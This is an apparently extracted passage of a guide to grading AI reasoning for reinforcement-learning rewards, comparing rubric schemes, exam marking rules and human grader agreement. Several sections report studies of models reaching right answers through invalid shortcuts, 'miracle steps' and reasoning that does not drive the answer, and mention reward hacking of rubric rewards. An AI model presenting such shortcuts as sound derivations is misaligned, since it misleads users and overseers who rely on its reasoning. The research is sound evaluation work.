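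The rubric is lenient on unproved assertions. It excludes only incorrect steps from coverage, so a true statement without proof can earn its full share of the 7 points and lose at most 1 for rigor. A solution that omits a justification loses at most 1 point, unless the skeleton lists that justification as a step, in which case the solution loses coverage and may also lose rigor marks.

Solutions that use unforeseen methods may score badly because the scheme's coverage depends on the skeleton. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues found that an AI grader given the skeleton agreed less with the human marks (0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement) than one given only the problem and the final answer (0.61). They suspect that the second grader was better at recognizing valid reasoning that departed from the skeleton.

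The same paper also has an automatic score with much larger penalties. It deducts up to 5 points out of 10 for the first error and up to 3 if the number of steps differs from the reference.

### Method marks and accuracy marks

School exams in the UK separate reasoning from results with codes beside each mark. In Pearson Edexcel's *General Marking Guidance* for A-level mathematics, an M mark is for knowing a method and attempting to apply it. An A mark is for accuracy, and a student can earn it only with the relevant M mark. A B mark is for accuracy regardless of method. Another exam board, AQA (2022), also has R marks for reasoning and E marks for explanation.

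Follow-through marks prevent a student from losing all the later marks because of one early mistake. AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024) includes a question in which students find a matrix and then multiply it by another. A student who starts with the wrong matrix but multiplies it correctly loses the first mark and gets the other two.

The Scottish examining body's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (SQA, 2024) has examiners mark all the work after an error. They award marks for that work only if it is about as difficult as it would have been without the error, so a student can't benefit from a mistake that makes the problem easier. Examiners withhold marks for errors and omissions rather than deducting them, and they don't penalize a student again for repeating an error within a question.

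The boards differ on what a correct answer without working should earn. AQA normally gives it full marks, because the answer implies the method, but gives nothing if the question asks for a proof or for working. SQA gives it nothing unless the marking instructions make an exception. Pearson Edexcel (2024) sometimes lets a correct answer imply the method on questions worth 1 or 2 marks, but requires working on longer ones. If a correct answer comes with clearly wrong working, an Edexcel (2023) scheme for a more basic mathematics qualification awards 0.

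Two other exam rules suit AI traces. If a student misreads a question without making it materially easier, Pearson Edexcel examiners mark the work and then deduct two of the A or B marks gained. This gives graders a fixed way to credit sound reasoning about the wrong problem. If a student makes several attempts with the same strategy and doesn't identify a final answer, SQA examiners award the lowest mark among them. If the strategies differ, they award the highest. Always counting the best attempt would encourage a model to write several and leave the grader to choose.

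The boards largely agree on how to treat unforeseen methods. AQA (2024) tells examiners to credit any valid method, and Pearson Edexcel usually gives full credit if the student shows the method clearly and reaches a correct solution. The exception is a question that requires a particular method.

### Criteria with positive and negative points

Outside mathematics, a solution may have no single line of argument to divide into checkpoints. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, uses a list of criteria for each conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative point value, and that a grader records whether the response meets it. A response loses points if it meets a negative criterion, such as one that describes dangerous advice.

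In its instructions for writing rubrics, *Rubrics as Rewards* sorts criteria by importance. An Essential criterion covers a critical fact or safety check, and a response that omits it is invalid. An Important criterion covers key reasoning or completeness, an Optional one covers style or extra depth, and a Pitfall covers a common mistake. A required final conclusion is Essential, but a requirement to reason before answering is only Important. The reasoning requirement checks that reasoning is present, so the rubric needs another criterion to check that the reasoning is valid.

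*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for turning signed criteria into a mark between 0 and 1:

Mark = (points for positive criteria met + size of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (total size of all criteria)

Suppose the positive criteria total 10 points and the negative ones total −5. A response that meets every positive criterion and avoids every fault gets 15/15. A blank response gets 5/15, because it avoids every fault. This 5-point offset cancels out in GRPO because it is added to the score of every response to the problem, but it matters if the designer sets a pass mark.

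If a serious fault only subtracts points, a response can still earn them back elsewhere. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, makes a confirmed Pitfall a veto that cancels the credit for both the answer and the positive criteria. A veto suits faults that nothing else in the response can make up for, but one mistake by the grader can take that credit away from a sound response.

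Under a list of criteria, an omitted justification loses points only if some criterion requires it. An unproved assertion can earn full credit if the criterion is worded "states" and none if it is worded "proves". A valid method that skips a listed step loses that step's points. To address this, *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates factual criteria, which check intermediate and final results, from process criteria, which check essential steps and logic. A response that meets every factual criterion gets full reward, whatever its process marks. This protects unusual methods, but it also gives full reward to invalid reasoning that produces all the expected results.

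The table compares how the schemes treat the three difficult cases.

| Scheme | Omitted justification | Unproved assertion | Unforeseen valid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic scale | 5–6 if minor, 3–4 if it invalidates the proof | Same choice | No obstacle |
| 0 to 7 checkpoints | Small deduction, cap or lost checkpoint | No credit for the claim | Credit for equivalent steps |
| 7-plus-3 rubric | Up to 1 point, plus coverage if a skeleton step is missing | Up to 1 point if the claim is true | May lose coverage |
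| Examination marks | Loses marks where the question requires working | Same | Usually full credit |
| Signed criteria | Costs points only if a criterion covers it | Depends on the criterion's verb | Loses points for any listed step it skips |

### One solution under three schemes

An invented problem shows how far the marks can diverge: find the largest whole number that divides n³ − n for every positive whole number n. The answer is 6. Suppose a model writes this solution:

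1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive numbers.
2. At least one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the product is always divisible by 2.
3. For n = 1, 2 and 3 the product is 0, 6 and 24. These are all divisible by 3, so the product always is.
4. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, the product is always divisible by 6.
5. For n = 2 the product is exactly 6, so no larger number works. Answer: 6.

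Only step 3 is invalid. Its conclusion is true, but three examples don't prove it. A valid argument would be that one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3.

Suppose the 0 to 7 scheme gives the checkpoints for the five steps 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1 points. The solution loses the 2 points for step 3 and gets 5. Under the 7-plus-3 rubric, with the valid versions of these steps as the skeleton, the solution covers four of the five steps and gets 5.6 of the 7 points. The answer adds 3, and the critical error at step 3 subtracts 0.6, for a total of 8.

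Suppose the signed criteria give 4 points for the answer and 2 points each for proving divisibility by 2, proving divisibility by 3 and showing that no larger number works. Drawing a general conclusion from examples is worth −5. The solution meets positive criteria worth 8 points but commits this fault, so the formula gives 8/15.

The table also shows one plausible variation on each scheme.

| Scheme | Mark | Share of maximum |
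|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 checkpoints | 5/7 | 71% |
| With a cap of 3 for arguing from examples | 3/7 | 43% |
| 7-plus-3 rubric | 8/10 | 80% |
| With the full deduction for lack of rigor | 7/10 | 70% |
| Signed criteria | 8/15 | 53% |
| With a veto for arguing from examples | 0 | 0% |

The same solution can therefore score anywhere from 0% to 80%, even though every grader agrees about which step is wrong. Much of the difference arises because the signed list penalizes the error twice. Step 3 fails the criterion for divisibility by 3 and also triggers the negative criterion. Without the negative criterion, the solution would get 8 out of 10, the same as under the 7-plus-3 rubric.

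A valid solution can even score lower than this flawed one. Another model might check all six possible remainders when n is divided by 6, show that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 each time, and then use n = 2 to rule out anything larger. This proof is complete, but it never factorizes the expression or treats 2 and 3 separately. A grader who matches it literally against the skeleton would find only steps 4 and 5, and give it 2.8 + 3 = 5.8 out of 10. A better skeleton would list only the two facts every solution has to establish, that 6 always divides the expression and that no larger number does.

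### Wording a criterion

A criterion should name something specific that a grader can find in the response. "Proves that n³ − n is divisible by 3 for every n" specifies a claim and the support it needs, whereas "Reasons carefully about divisibility" leaves each grader to decide what counts as careful. The verb matters because a response can mention or state a claim without proving it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that a program can check against a known value, such as an option letter or a time, from those that require understanding language. Having a program check the first kind lets graders concentrate on the reasoning.

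Each criterion should contain one requirement. Under the HealthBench grading instructions in *MEDIC* (2024), a response fails a criterion with several parts if it fails any part. If one criterion requires proofs of divisibility by both 2 and 3, a model that proves one gets the same mark as a model that proves neither. But if a criterion introduces a list with "such as" or "including", the response doesn't have to contain every item. If every item is necessary, each should have its own criterion.

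Criteria should also be independent, so that a solution doesn't lose points more than once for the same fault. If two criteria cover the same gap, the rubric can include a rule to award only the larger, as Ma and colleagues' schemes do. Negative criteria are best kept for harm that the positive criteria don't capture, such as a false claim that a reader might act on.

A criterion should describe the result to establish and name a method only if the problem requires it. The proof by remainders would fail the criterion "Uses the factorization (n − 1)n(n + 1)" but meet "Proves that 6 always divides n³ − n, by any valid method". Ma and colleagues also warn against requiring particular labels or variable names unless the logic depends on them.

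The wording of negative criteria has to match the scoring formula. In *V-Rubrics*, a Pitfall states that the solution avoids a fault, so "met" is always good. In the formula from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a negative criterion describes the fault itself, so "met" is bad. Mixing the two conventions would reward the mistakes the rubric was meant to penalize.

Finally, the rubric's author should try each criterion on real solutions. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, automate a similar test for criteria that a model writes about its own reasoning. They keep a criterion only if some responses to a problem meet it and others don't, and if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with a right answer. The first condition removes criteria that can't distinguish between responses. The second may also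 remove criteria that are good at catching invalid reasoning behind right answers, because these may correlate only weakly with correctness. For a rubric meant to catch such reasoning, a better test is to have graders apply the criterion to solutions that reach the right answer and that experts have already checked for valid reasoning.

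## Grading a right answer reached by invalid reasoning

Grading schemes differ in whether they penalize an invalid step that leads to the right answer. An answer-only reward never does, while first-error labeling always penalizes a false step. Points schemes deduct part of the mark. For example, the 7-plus-3 rubric gives at most 3 points out of 10, all for the answer, to a solution that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by canceling the 6s.

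First-error labeling can still miss a lucky answer, because the solution may contain no false step. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied solutions that reach the right answer by a shortcut, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits. An AI grader that looked only for faulty steps passed 14.7% of 109 such solutions. It also flagged 53% of 117 right-answer solutions that took no shortcut, because they contained local slips. Under the rules of *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, an unsupported but plausible claim isn't an error. A rubric meant to catch lucky answers therefore has to require that each essential claim be supported as well as true.

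A penalty also has no effect if graders miss the error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested eight AI graders on reasoning traces for physics questions. On average, they flagged about 52% of the traces that reached the right answer but contained an error. Telling the graders the correct answer raised detection on wrong-answer traces by 30 percentage points. Detection on the flawed right-answer traces fell to about 44%, a drop that could be due to chance.

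### Six types of false positive

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the false positives of a small model, trained only on whether its answers were right, by type of fault. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the list of types from 680 solutions to 170 competition problems. Four PhD students then checked the solutions and helped refine the list. One solution can contain several types of fault.

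The table also rates the severity of each fault, which Mang and colleagues don't do. A fault is fatal if the written argument doesn't support the answer, minor if someone could correct it without changing the rest of the argument, and a gap in presentation if the reasoning holds but omits a line the reader can supply.

| Type | Count | Example | Usual severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0. The solution is x = 2, so the division was safe. | Minor, or a gap in presentation |
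| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Crosses out the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4. | Fatal |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is. | Fatal, unless a short argument covers the other cases |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused working, with no justification. | Fatal |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral. The largest area does occur in that case. | Fatal, unless the assumption is easy to justify |
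| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x. | Minor |

Numerical coincidence is the clearest fatal fault, because the method fails when the numbers change. In one of Mang and colleagues' examples, a model finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22. The question asks for the numerator plus the denominator, and both fractions give 29. In another example, the model has to reverse a three-part transformation six times. It counts each part as a whole reversal, so it reverses the transformation only twice. The answer is still right because applying this transformation twice returns any point to where it started.

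A miracle step is fatal when the correct value contradicts the working before it. In one example, a model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and on the next line gives the correct value, x = 73. If the earlier working is sound, a sudden value may only mean that the model skipped some arithmetic. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) deleted a required calculation from worked solutions and asked AI graders whether the answer followed. The graders passed 78% to 99% of these solutions, which the paper describes as defensible where the reader can infer the missing step.

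Inductive overgeneralization is fatal when proving the general claim is the whole problem, as with n² + n, but it can be less serious when the claim is one part of a longer solution. One competition problem asks for the last digit of the sum of row 2023 in a triangle of numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet found by enumeration that the sums of rows 1 and 21 had the same last digit, then stated without proof that the pattern repeats. They could have proved this in one line, since each sum depends only on the previous sum and the row number, so the pattern must repeat once the last digits of both repeat together.

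An unverified assumption is fatal if it replaces the main work. If a problem asks for the largest triangle, a solver who assumes it is equilateral skips the optimization, while one who cites a suitable theorem only leaves out its proof. In a geometry problem with four points on a line, all four of the leading models that Mang and colleagues tested failed to consider other orders of the points. A grader has to work out whether another order is possible before deciding how much the omission matters.

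Failing to check a precondition is the most common type of flaw and often the least serious. If the problem already states that x is positive, dividing by x without comment is only a gap in presentation. If nothing in the problem rules out x = 0, the solver should have checked that case, even though it didn't affect the answer.

Outcome irrelevance covers slips that can't change the answer, such as an arithmetic error in an optional check after a complete derivation. Mang and colleagues also include pairs of errors that cancel each other out. Such pairs are closer to numerical coincidence, because correcting only one error would make the answer wrong, and a rubric should treat them as fatal.

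Errors that undermine the argument for a right answer may be rare in stronger models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions in many subjects. Of 154 right answers, 24 contained a false step. Eight of these errors were in abandoned explorations or were later repaired, seven were in side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the result. Only two undermined the argument. In one, the model correctly answered that a mute lowers a violin's resonance frequency, but its reason was about amplitude, a different quantity.

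Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the number of right answers penalized depends heavily on the definition of invalid reasoning. Penalizing every false step would affect 16% of these right answers, compared with about 1% if only fatal ones were penalized.

### Right answers without any reasoning

Mang and colleagues tested whether the small model could produce correct answers without reasoning. They made it give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely candidates. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where the model's written solutions had contained miracle steps, and 63% for problems with other types of false positive.

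This suggests that the model sometimes has the answer available and jumps to it when the derivation fails. Mang and colleagues think memorization from earlier training probably contributes. They consider guessing a poor explanation because answers to AIME problems, for example, can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. But the evidence is a correlation, as they acknowledge, and some problems may offer better clues to the answer. Even when the answer is among 64 candidates, the model may not be able to pick it out.

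Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested more directly whether a model uses its reasoning. They cut traces short at successive points and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. They trained a small model on 40 kinds of task, including puzzles, and rewarded only its final answers. On 18 of these tasks, cutting the trace after training made little difference, so the answer was effectively fixed before the model wrote the reasoning. A grader who penalizes a bad step in such a trace is penalizing text that had little influence on the answer.

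### How often leading models do it

Mang and colleagues also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 hard questions, and human graders marked one response per question. False positives made up 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates, from 14% to 48%, are much higher than they would be on ordinary problems, because the team chose questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only ever through faulty reasoning. The graders also found o4-mini's reasoning so terse that some apparent faults may have been skipped steps.

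Ren and colleagues provide broader figures for 2026. They collected 3,528 solutions to competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of three AI graders judged whether each solution had replaced an essential step with a shortcut. The table gives results for eight of the eleven models, including GPT-4.1, which was deliberately chosen as a weaker reference.

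| Model | Problems answered correctly | Right answers that used a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

The ranking is less reliable than it looks because two of the ranked models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, were also on the grading panel and couldn't judge their own solutions. Flagging one of their solutions required both remaining graders to agree, whereas flagging another model's solution took only two votes out of three. This makes the two models' rates look lower.

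The lowest rates in the table could be too high, although Ren and colleagues call all the rates lower bounds. On 293 solutions that experts had marked, the panel missed 40 of 103 shortcuts (39%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 sound solutions (17%). Misses outnumbered false alarms because about a third of that sample used shortcuts. If only a tenth of a model's right answers used shortcuts, then at the same error rates the panel would miss about 4 in every 100 right answers and wrongly flag about 15.

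Difficulty has a clearer effect. Counting both right and wrong solutions, the panel found shortcuts in 2.2% of those for easy textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam. The type of answer may matter too. Shortcuts were least common on a hard physics benchmark whose answers are symbolic formulas, which are harder to guess and check than whole numbers. Someone setting a penalty should therefore measure the shortcut rate on their own problems.

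### The case for a heavy penalty

The main argument for a heavy penalty is that training will otherwise reinforce shortcuts that fail on other problems, as the digit trick does.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, provide the best reply. They prove that an answer-only reward still favors sound reasoning on average, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and σ the spread of the rewards. For a large group of responses to one problem, the average advantages in GRPO are:

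- Sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ
- Unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

If p is 0.5, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Sound reasoning then has an average advantage of +0.61 and unsound reasoning −0.61. Training still reinforces each false positive, which has an advantage of +0.82, but unsound reasoning gives a wrong answer 70% of the time, and those failures outweigh the lucky successes.

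The result depends on α being larger than β. If a model has memorized the answer, a nonsensical derivation may succeed as often as a sound one. If shortcuts work better, training favors them. Ren and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max were right slightly more often when they took a shortcut than when they didn't (their figures imply about 43% against 42% for Opus 4.7). These rates pool many problems, while the theorem concerns responses to a single problem, but they suggest that the assumption may not always hold.

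The same concern applies outside mathematics. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning from supplied text, found that 49.5% of traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the right answer. In some cases the model relied on remembered facts, and in others it corrected itself later.

Yu and colleagues' results also count against relying on answers alone. During answer-only training, the reasoning's influence on the answer fell on 19 of their 40 tasks. The share of traces from which another model could work out the answer without seeing the question fell on 17 of the 40. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The study used small models, and neither measure checks whether each step is valid.

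A penalty for invalid reasoning is therefore most useful on problems where shortcuts often succeed, such as those with memorized or easily checked answers. Where invalid reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, grading the answer already discourages it.

### The case against, and the replies

One objection is that graders make mistakes. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks with people's on 859 solutions with right answers. Gemini flagged 295 of the 304 that people had faulted, but also 93 of the 555 they had passed, so about one flag in four was wrong. If only 10 of every 100 such solutions were flawed, then at the same error rates Gemini would flag about 15 sound solutions along with nearly all the flawed ones.

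Human graders also disagree about whether reasoning is faulty. For one model that Uesato and colleagues tested, 7.9% of right answers had faulty reasoning if both graders had to find an error, and 31.7% did if one was enough.

An imperfect grader can still push training in the right direction. A grader with Gemini's error rates would penalize 97% of flawed solutions and 17% of sound ones, so sound reasoning would still earn more on average. This works if the false alarms are random, but if they mostly affect unusual methods, training would discourage those methods. Applying the full penalty only when two graders agree that a fault is fatal reduces this risk, but some flawed solutions will then escape the full penalty.

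Experts also normally skip steps. A mathematician may cite a theorem or leave out routine algebra, and a rubric that penalizes every omission would favor long-winded solutions. But a guess can look much like a citation. Ren and colleagues examined a model that had to find the longest route through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model stated that the maximum for an even number of points was "known to be" a certain formula, checked the formula for 4, 6 and 8 points, and used it.

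Ren and colleagues separate legitimate steps from shortcuts with three questions, which a rubric could adopt:

- Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test?
- Does it avoid the required kind of reasoning, rather than carry it out by another method?
- Does the solution show only that the answer fits some of the conditions, without establishing that it is correct?

In two of their chemistry examples, a model tested a candidate answer, but only the first model showed that its answer was right. It used the given data to derive an equation for the unknown metal in a salt, then tried iron, checked every condition and ruled out the alternatives. The second model recalled thallium sulfate and checked only that it contained the stated 81% of metal. It never calculated the metal content of thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%).

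The remaining objection is that the answer may be all the user needs. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimates their size, tests nearby numbers and finds six whose product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the search replaces the intended number theory. But if the six numbers are prime, the matching product proves the answer correct, because a number has only one prime factorization. A penalty here would make sense only if the purpose were to teach or test that number theory.

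For many other questions, however, the user can't check the answer and has to rely on the reasoning. The reward also affects how the model handles future problems whose answers nobody knows yet. These are reasons to make a training rubric stricter than a user who only wants this one result would be.

Ren and colleagues tested how strictness affects models' answers by telling models to avoid shortcuts and allowing them to decline a problem. Under the strictest instruction, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of responses that were right without a shortcut fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost answers had therefore relied on shortcuts, but the models also gave up on some problems they could have solved properly. Under a milder instruction, the share of competition mathematics responses that were right without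 a shortcut rose from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models had already been trained when they received these instructions, so a penalty during training might have different effects.

Together, these arguments favor scaling the penalty to the severity of the fault. A fatal fault can remove most or all of the credit for a right answer, a minor one should remove little, and a gap in presentation should remove none unless the task asked for full working.

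### Sound reasoning with a late slip

The opposite case is a solution that is sound until a slip near the end makes the answer wrong. An answer-only reward gives it 0, the same score as nonsense. Under DeepMind's and OpenAI's step labels, the steps before the slip still get good marks.

The 7-plus-3 rubric gives a mostly sound solution with a wrong answer more points than a lucky right answer. Suppose a solution covers the first four steps of a five-step skeleton and makes its only error in the last. It gets 5.6 points for the steps, loses 0.2 for the error and gets nothing for the answer, for a total of 5.4. The digit trick gets at most 3, but an answer-only reward would rank it higher.

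For training, it is usually better to score a sound solution with a late slip above a right answer reached by invalid reasoning. The solution with the slip contains a method that works on other problems, and correcting one line would make it right. Partial credit needn't teach carelessness, as long as a fully correct solution earns more. On a hard problem where no response is fully correct, the one with the late slip is also the best example available. This order is harder to defend when someone will act on the answer without reading the working, such as a drug dose.

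Some schemes base the penalty for an error on its position. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng and colleagues found that first errors were most common at steps 3 to 5, and their automatic score deducts more for earlier ones. But position is a poor guide to severity. The instructions for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* describe a trace that misreads a height R as 2R in step 2 and then uses 2R consistently. A separate error in step 7 makes the answer wrong, but a penalty based on position would fall on the earlier misreading. It is better to base the penalty on how much of the solution would have to change to correct the error.

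Sometimes a model is marked wrong because of a flaw in the reference answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* closely reviewed 99 physics questions and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. It dropped another question, on metal fatigue, because the answer assumed 10 million load cycles when 1 million is an equally standard choice. A model that chose 1 million would have been marked wrong despite sound reasoning.

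Rounding can have the same effect. If the reference answer is 0.175, a model's answer of 0.18 is within Ren and colleagues' 5% tolerance but may fail the stricter precision rule in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. If a grader finds no fault in a solution with a wrong answer, someone should check the answer key and the tolerance before the model loses any reward.

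## Choosing, instructing and checking human graders

Uesato and colleagues had two people grade each solution to measure how often right answers came with bad reasoning. For their best model, the rate was 3.4% averaged over the graders, 6.8% if an error found by either grader counted, and 0.0% if both had to find one. Whenever one grader found a fault in these solutions, the other passed the solution. Depending on the rule, a penalty for invalid reasoning would have affected about one in fifteen of this model's right answers or none of them.

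Disagreement this large hides small differences between models. Four of the training methods had error rates between 3.4% and 3.8%, but the range for each was at least six percentage points wide. The study's main contrast still holds, because one model trained only on final answers had a higher error rate when both graders had to agree on an error (7.9%) than the best model had when one grader was enough.

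Developers try to reduce disagreement among graders by recruiting people who know the subject, screening and training them, and mixing questions with known answers into their work. They also have two people grade some of the solutions, then settle any differences.

### Recruiting and screening

Harder problems need graders with more expertise. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected marks on more than 5,000 AI-written proofs from 13 judges. All had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of selection for it. Only judges qualified in undergraduate mathematics received undergraduate problems, and any judge could decline a proof that was too complex or convoluted. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, included problems up to the level of doctoral qualifying exams and used experts with PhD-level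 training.

Graders need screening even for grade-school mathematics. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates and accepted 21. The test used solutions in which three of the paper's authors agreed on the first major mistake, and candidates had to mark at least three out of four correctly. At OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues gave candidates 30 questions and accepted those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers had marked every step that a grader could reasonably call incorrect, so candidates didn't fail for choosing a different defensible step.

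Both tests had a pass mark of 75%, but the 30-question test is much better at excluding weak candidates than the four-question test. If each question is marked right or wrong, someone who gets 60% of such questions right has a 48% chance of passing the short test and a 4% chance of passing the long one. For someone who gets 90% right, the chances are 95% and 99%.

### Training and control questions

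Dekoninck and colleagues began with a pilot in which four experienced judges marked about 300 proofs, with roughly 35% marked twice. The team encouraged the judges to ask about even small ambiguities and then revised the instructions. For the ProofBench dataset, Ma and colleagues had two experts independently mark 108 proofs, discuss their disagreements and refine the grading rules before passing on what they had learned to the other experts. A pilot is the least disruptive time to revise the rules, because after a later change, new marks follow a different standard from earlier ones.

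Researchers can check whether graders keep to the standard by giving them control problems, whose answers the researchers already know. OpenAI's main labelling phase had ten rounds, each with 10 to 20 control problems mixed at random into graders' ordinary work. Lightman and colleagues used the results to remove graders whose quality had slipped too far and to prepare teaching material on common mistakes.

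A low score on one round of control questions is weak evidence against a grader. A grader who is right 90% of the time and answers 15 control questions per round has about a 6% chance of scoring below 75% in a given round, and a more than 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds. It is safer to combine the results of several rounds before removing anyone.

Researchers can make control questions by inserting errors into correct solutions. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started from reference solutions to Olympiad problems, chose a target mark out of 7, and added errors meant to lower the solution to that mark. They also had a language model do this. When experts checked 50 of the model's versions, their marks matched the target exactly for 67% and came within one point for 83%. Experts should therefore mark these questions before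 anyone uses them to judge graders.

Quality control also uses up part of the labelling budget. OpenAI collected about 1.09 million step labels and kept about 800,000, after discarding those used for quality control and those from tasks that graders couldn't complete.

### Marking twice and settling disagreements

Uesato and colleagues had 20% of their training solutions marked twice. They dropped graders who agreed with others on fewer than 75% of these solutions, which removed four of the 21 graders and about 20% of the data. Most graders agreed with others either very often or much less often, so removing a few people made a large difference.

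Low agreement with other graders doesn't prove that a grader is wrong, because a careful grader may be the only one to notice an error. Uesato and colleagues therefore inspected the disagreements and found that the graders they had dropped were usually the ones mistaken.

In the Open Proof Corpus, judges marked about 10% of the proofs twice. A coordinator examined each disagreement to see whether a judge had misunderstood something, the instructions were ambiguous, or someone had missed an error. Most disagreements came from missed errors, which clearer instructions couldn't fix, so a second reading is more useful for catching them.

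Ma and colleagues had two experts mark 41% of their proofs, and required a discussion whenever the marks differed by more than one point out of 7. The experts first had to agree which of four bands a proof belonged to: incorrect (0), partial progress (1 to 3), nearly complete (4 to 6) or fully correct (7). They then settled the exact mark. Graders who apply penalties could similarly agree first on whether a fault is fatal and then on how many points to deduct.

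ProcessBench used voting instead. Discarding solutions on which too few graders agreed gives a cleaner test set but removes the borderline cases that a training rubric will have to handle. Whichever method a project uses, it should keep the original marks as well as the settled ones, because the settled marks don't show how uncertain the graders were.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of solutions on which two graders give the same mark. It can be misleading when faults are rare. In this invented example, two graders look for reasoning faults in 200 solutions with right answers:

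| | Second grader finds a fault | Second grader finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader finds a fault | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| First grader finds none | 13 | 165 | 178 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

The two graders agree on 174 of the 200 solutions, or 87%. But a second grader who passed everything without reading it would agree with the first on 178, or 89%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Each grader finds a fault in 11% of solutions. If each picked those solutions at random, both would find a fault in 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.2% of solutions and neither would in 0.89 × 0.89 = 79.2%, so they would agree on 80.4% by chance.

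Kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.87 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804) = 0.34

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The grader who passed everything would score 0. If each grader instead found faults in half the solutions and they still agreed on 87%, kappa would be 0.74.

The numbers in the example match the agreement Uesato and colleagues reported on solutions with right answers, which was 87% with a kappa of 0.34. On their training solutions, where graders had to locate the first error, agreement was 92% and kappa was 0.915. The second kappa is slightly too high because the team had used the same solutions to remove graders who disagreed.

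Researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement between marks on a points scale. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. Ospanov and colleagues cite 0.70 as an acceptable level for automated scoring in general education, but note that other fields have different requirements.

The table gives figures from five projects, including *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, for which several people independently graded answers to 18 questions.

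| Source | What graders judged | Exact agreement | Within 1 point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Whether a right-answer solution has an error | 87% | – | 0.34 |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Whether a proof is correct | 90.4% | – | About 0.80 |
| Ma and colleagues | Proof, 0 to 7 | – | 87.5% | – |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Proof with inserted errors, 0 to 7 | 58% | 85% | 0.76 (weighted) |
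| *IMProofBench* | Progress on a research problem, 0 to 3 | 56.2% | 89.6% | 0.40 |

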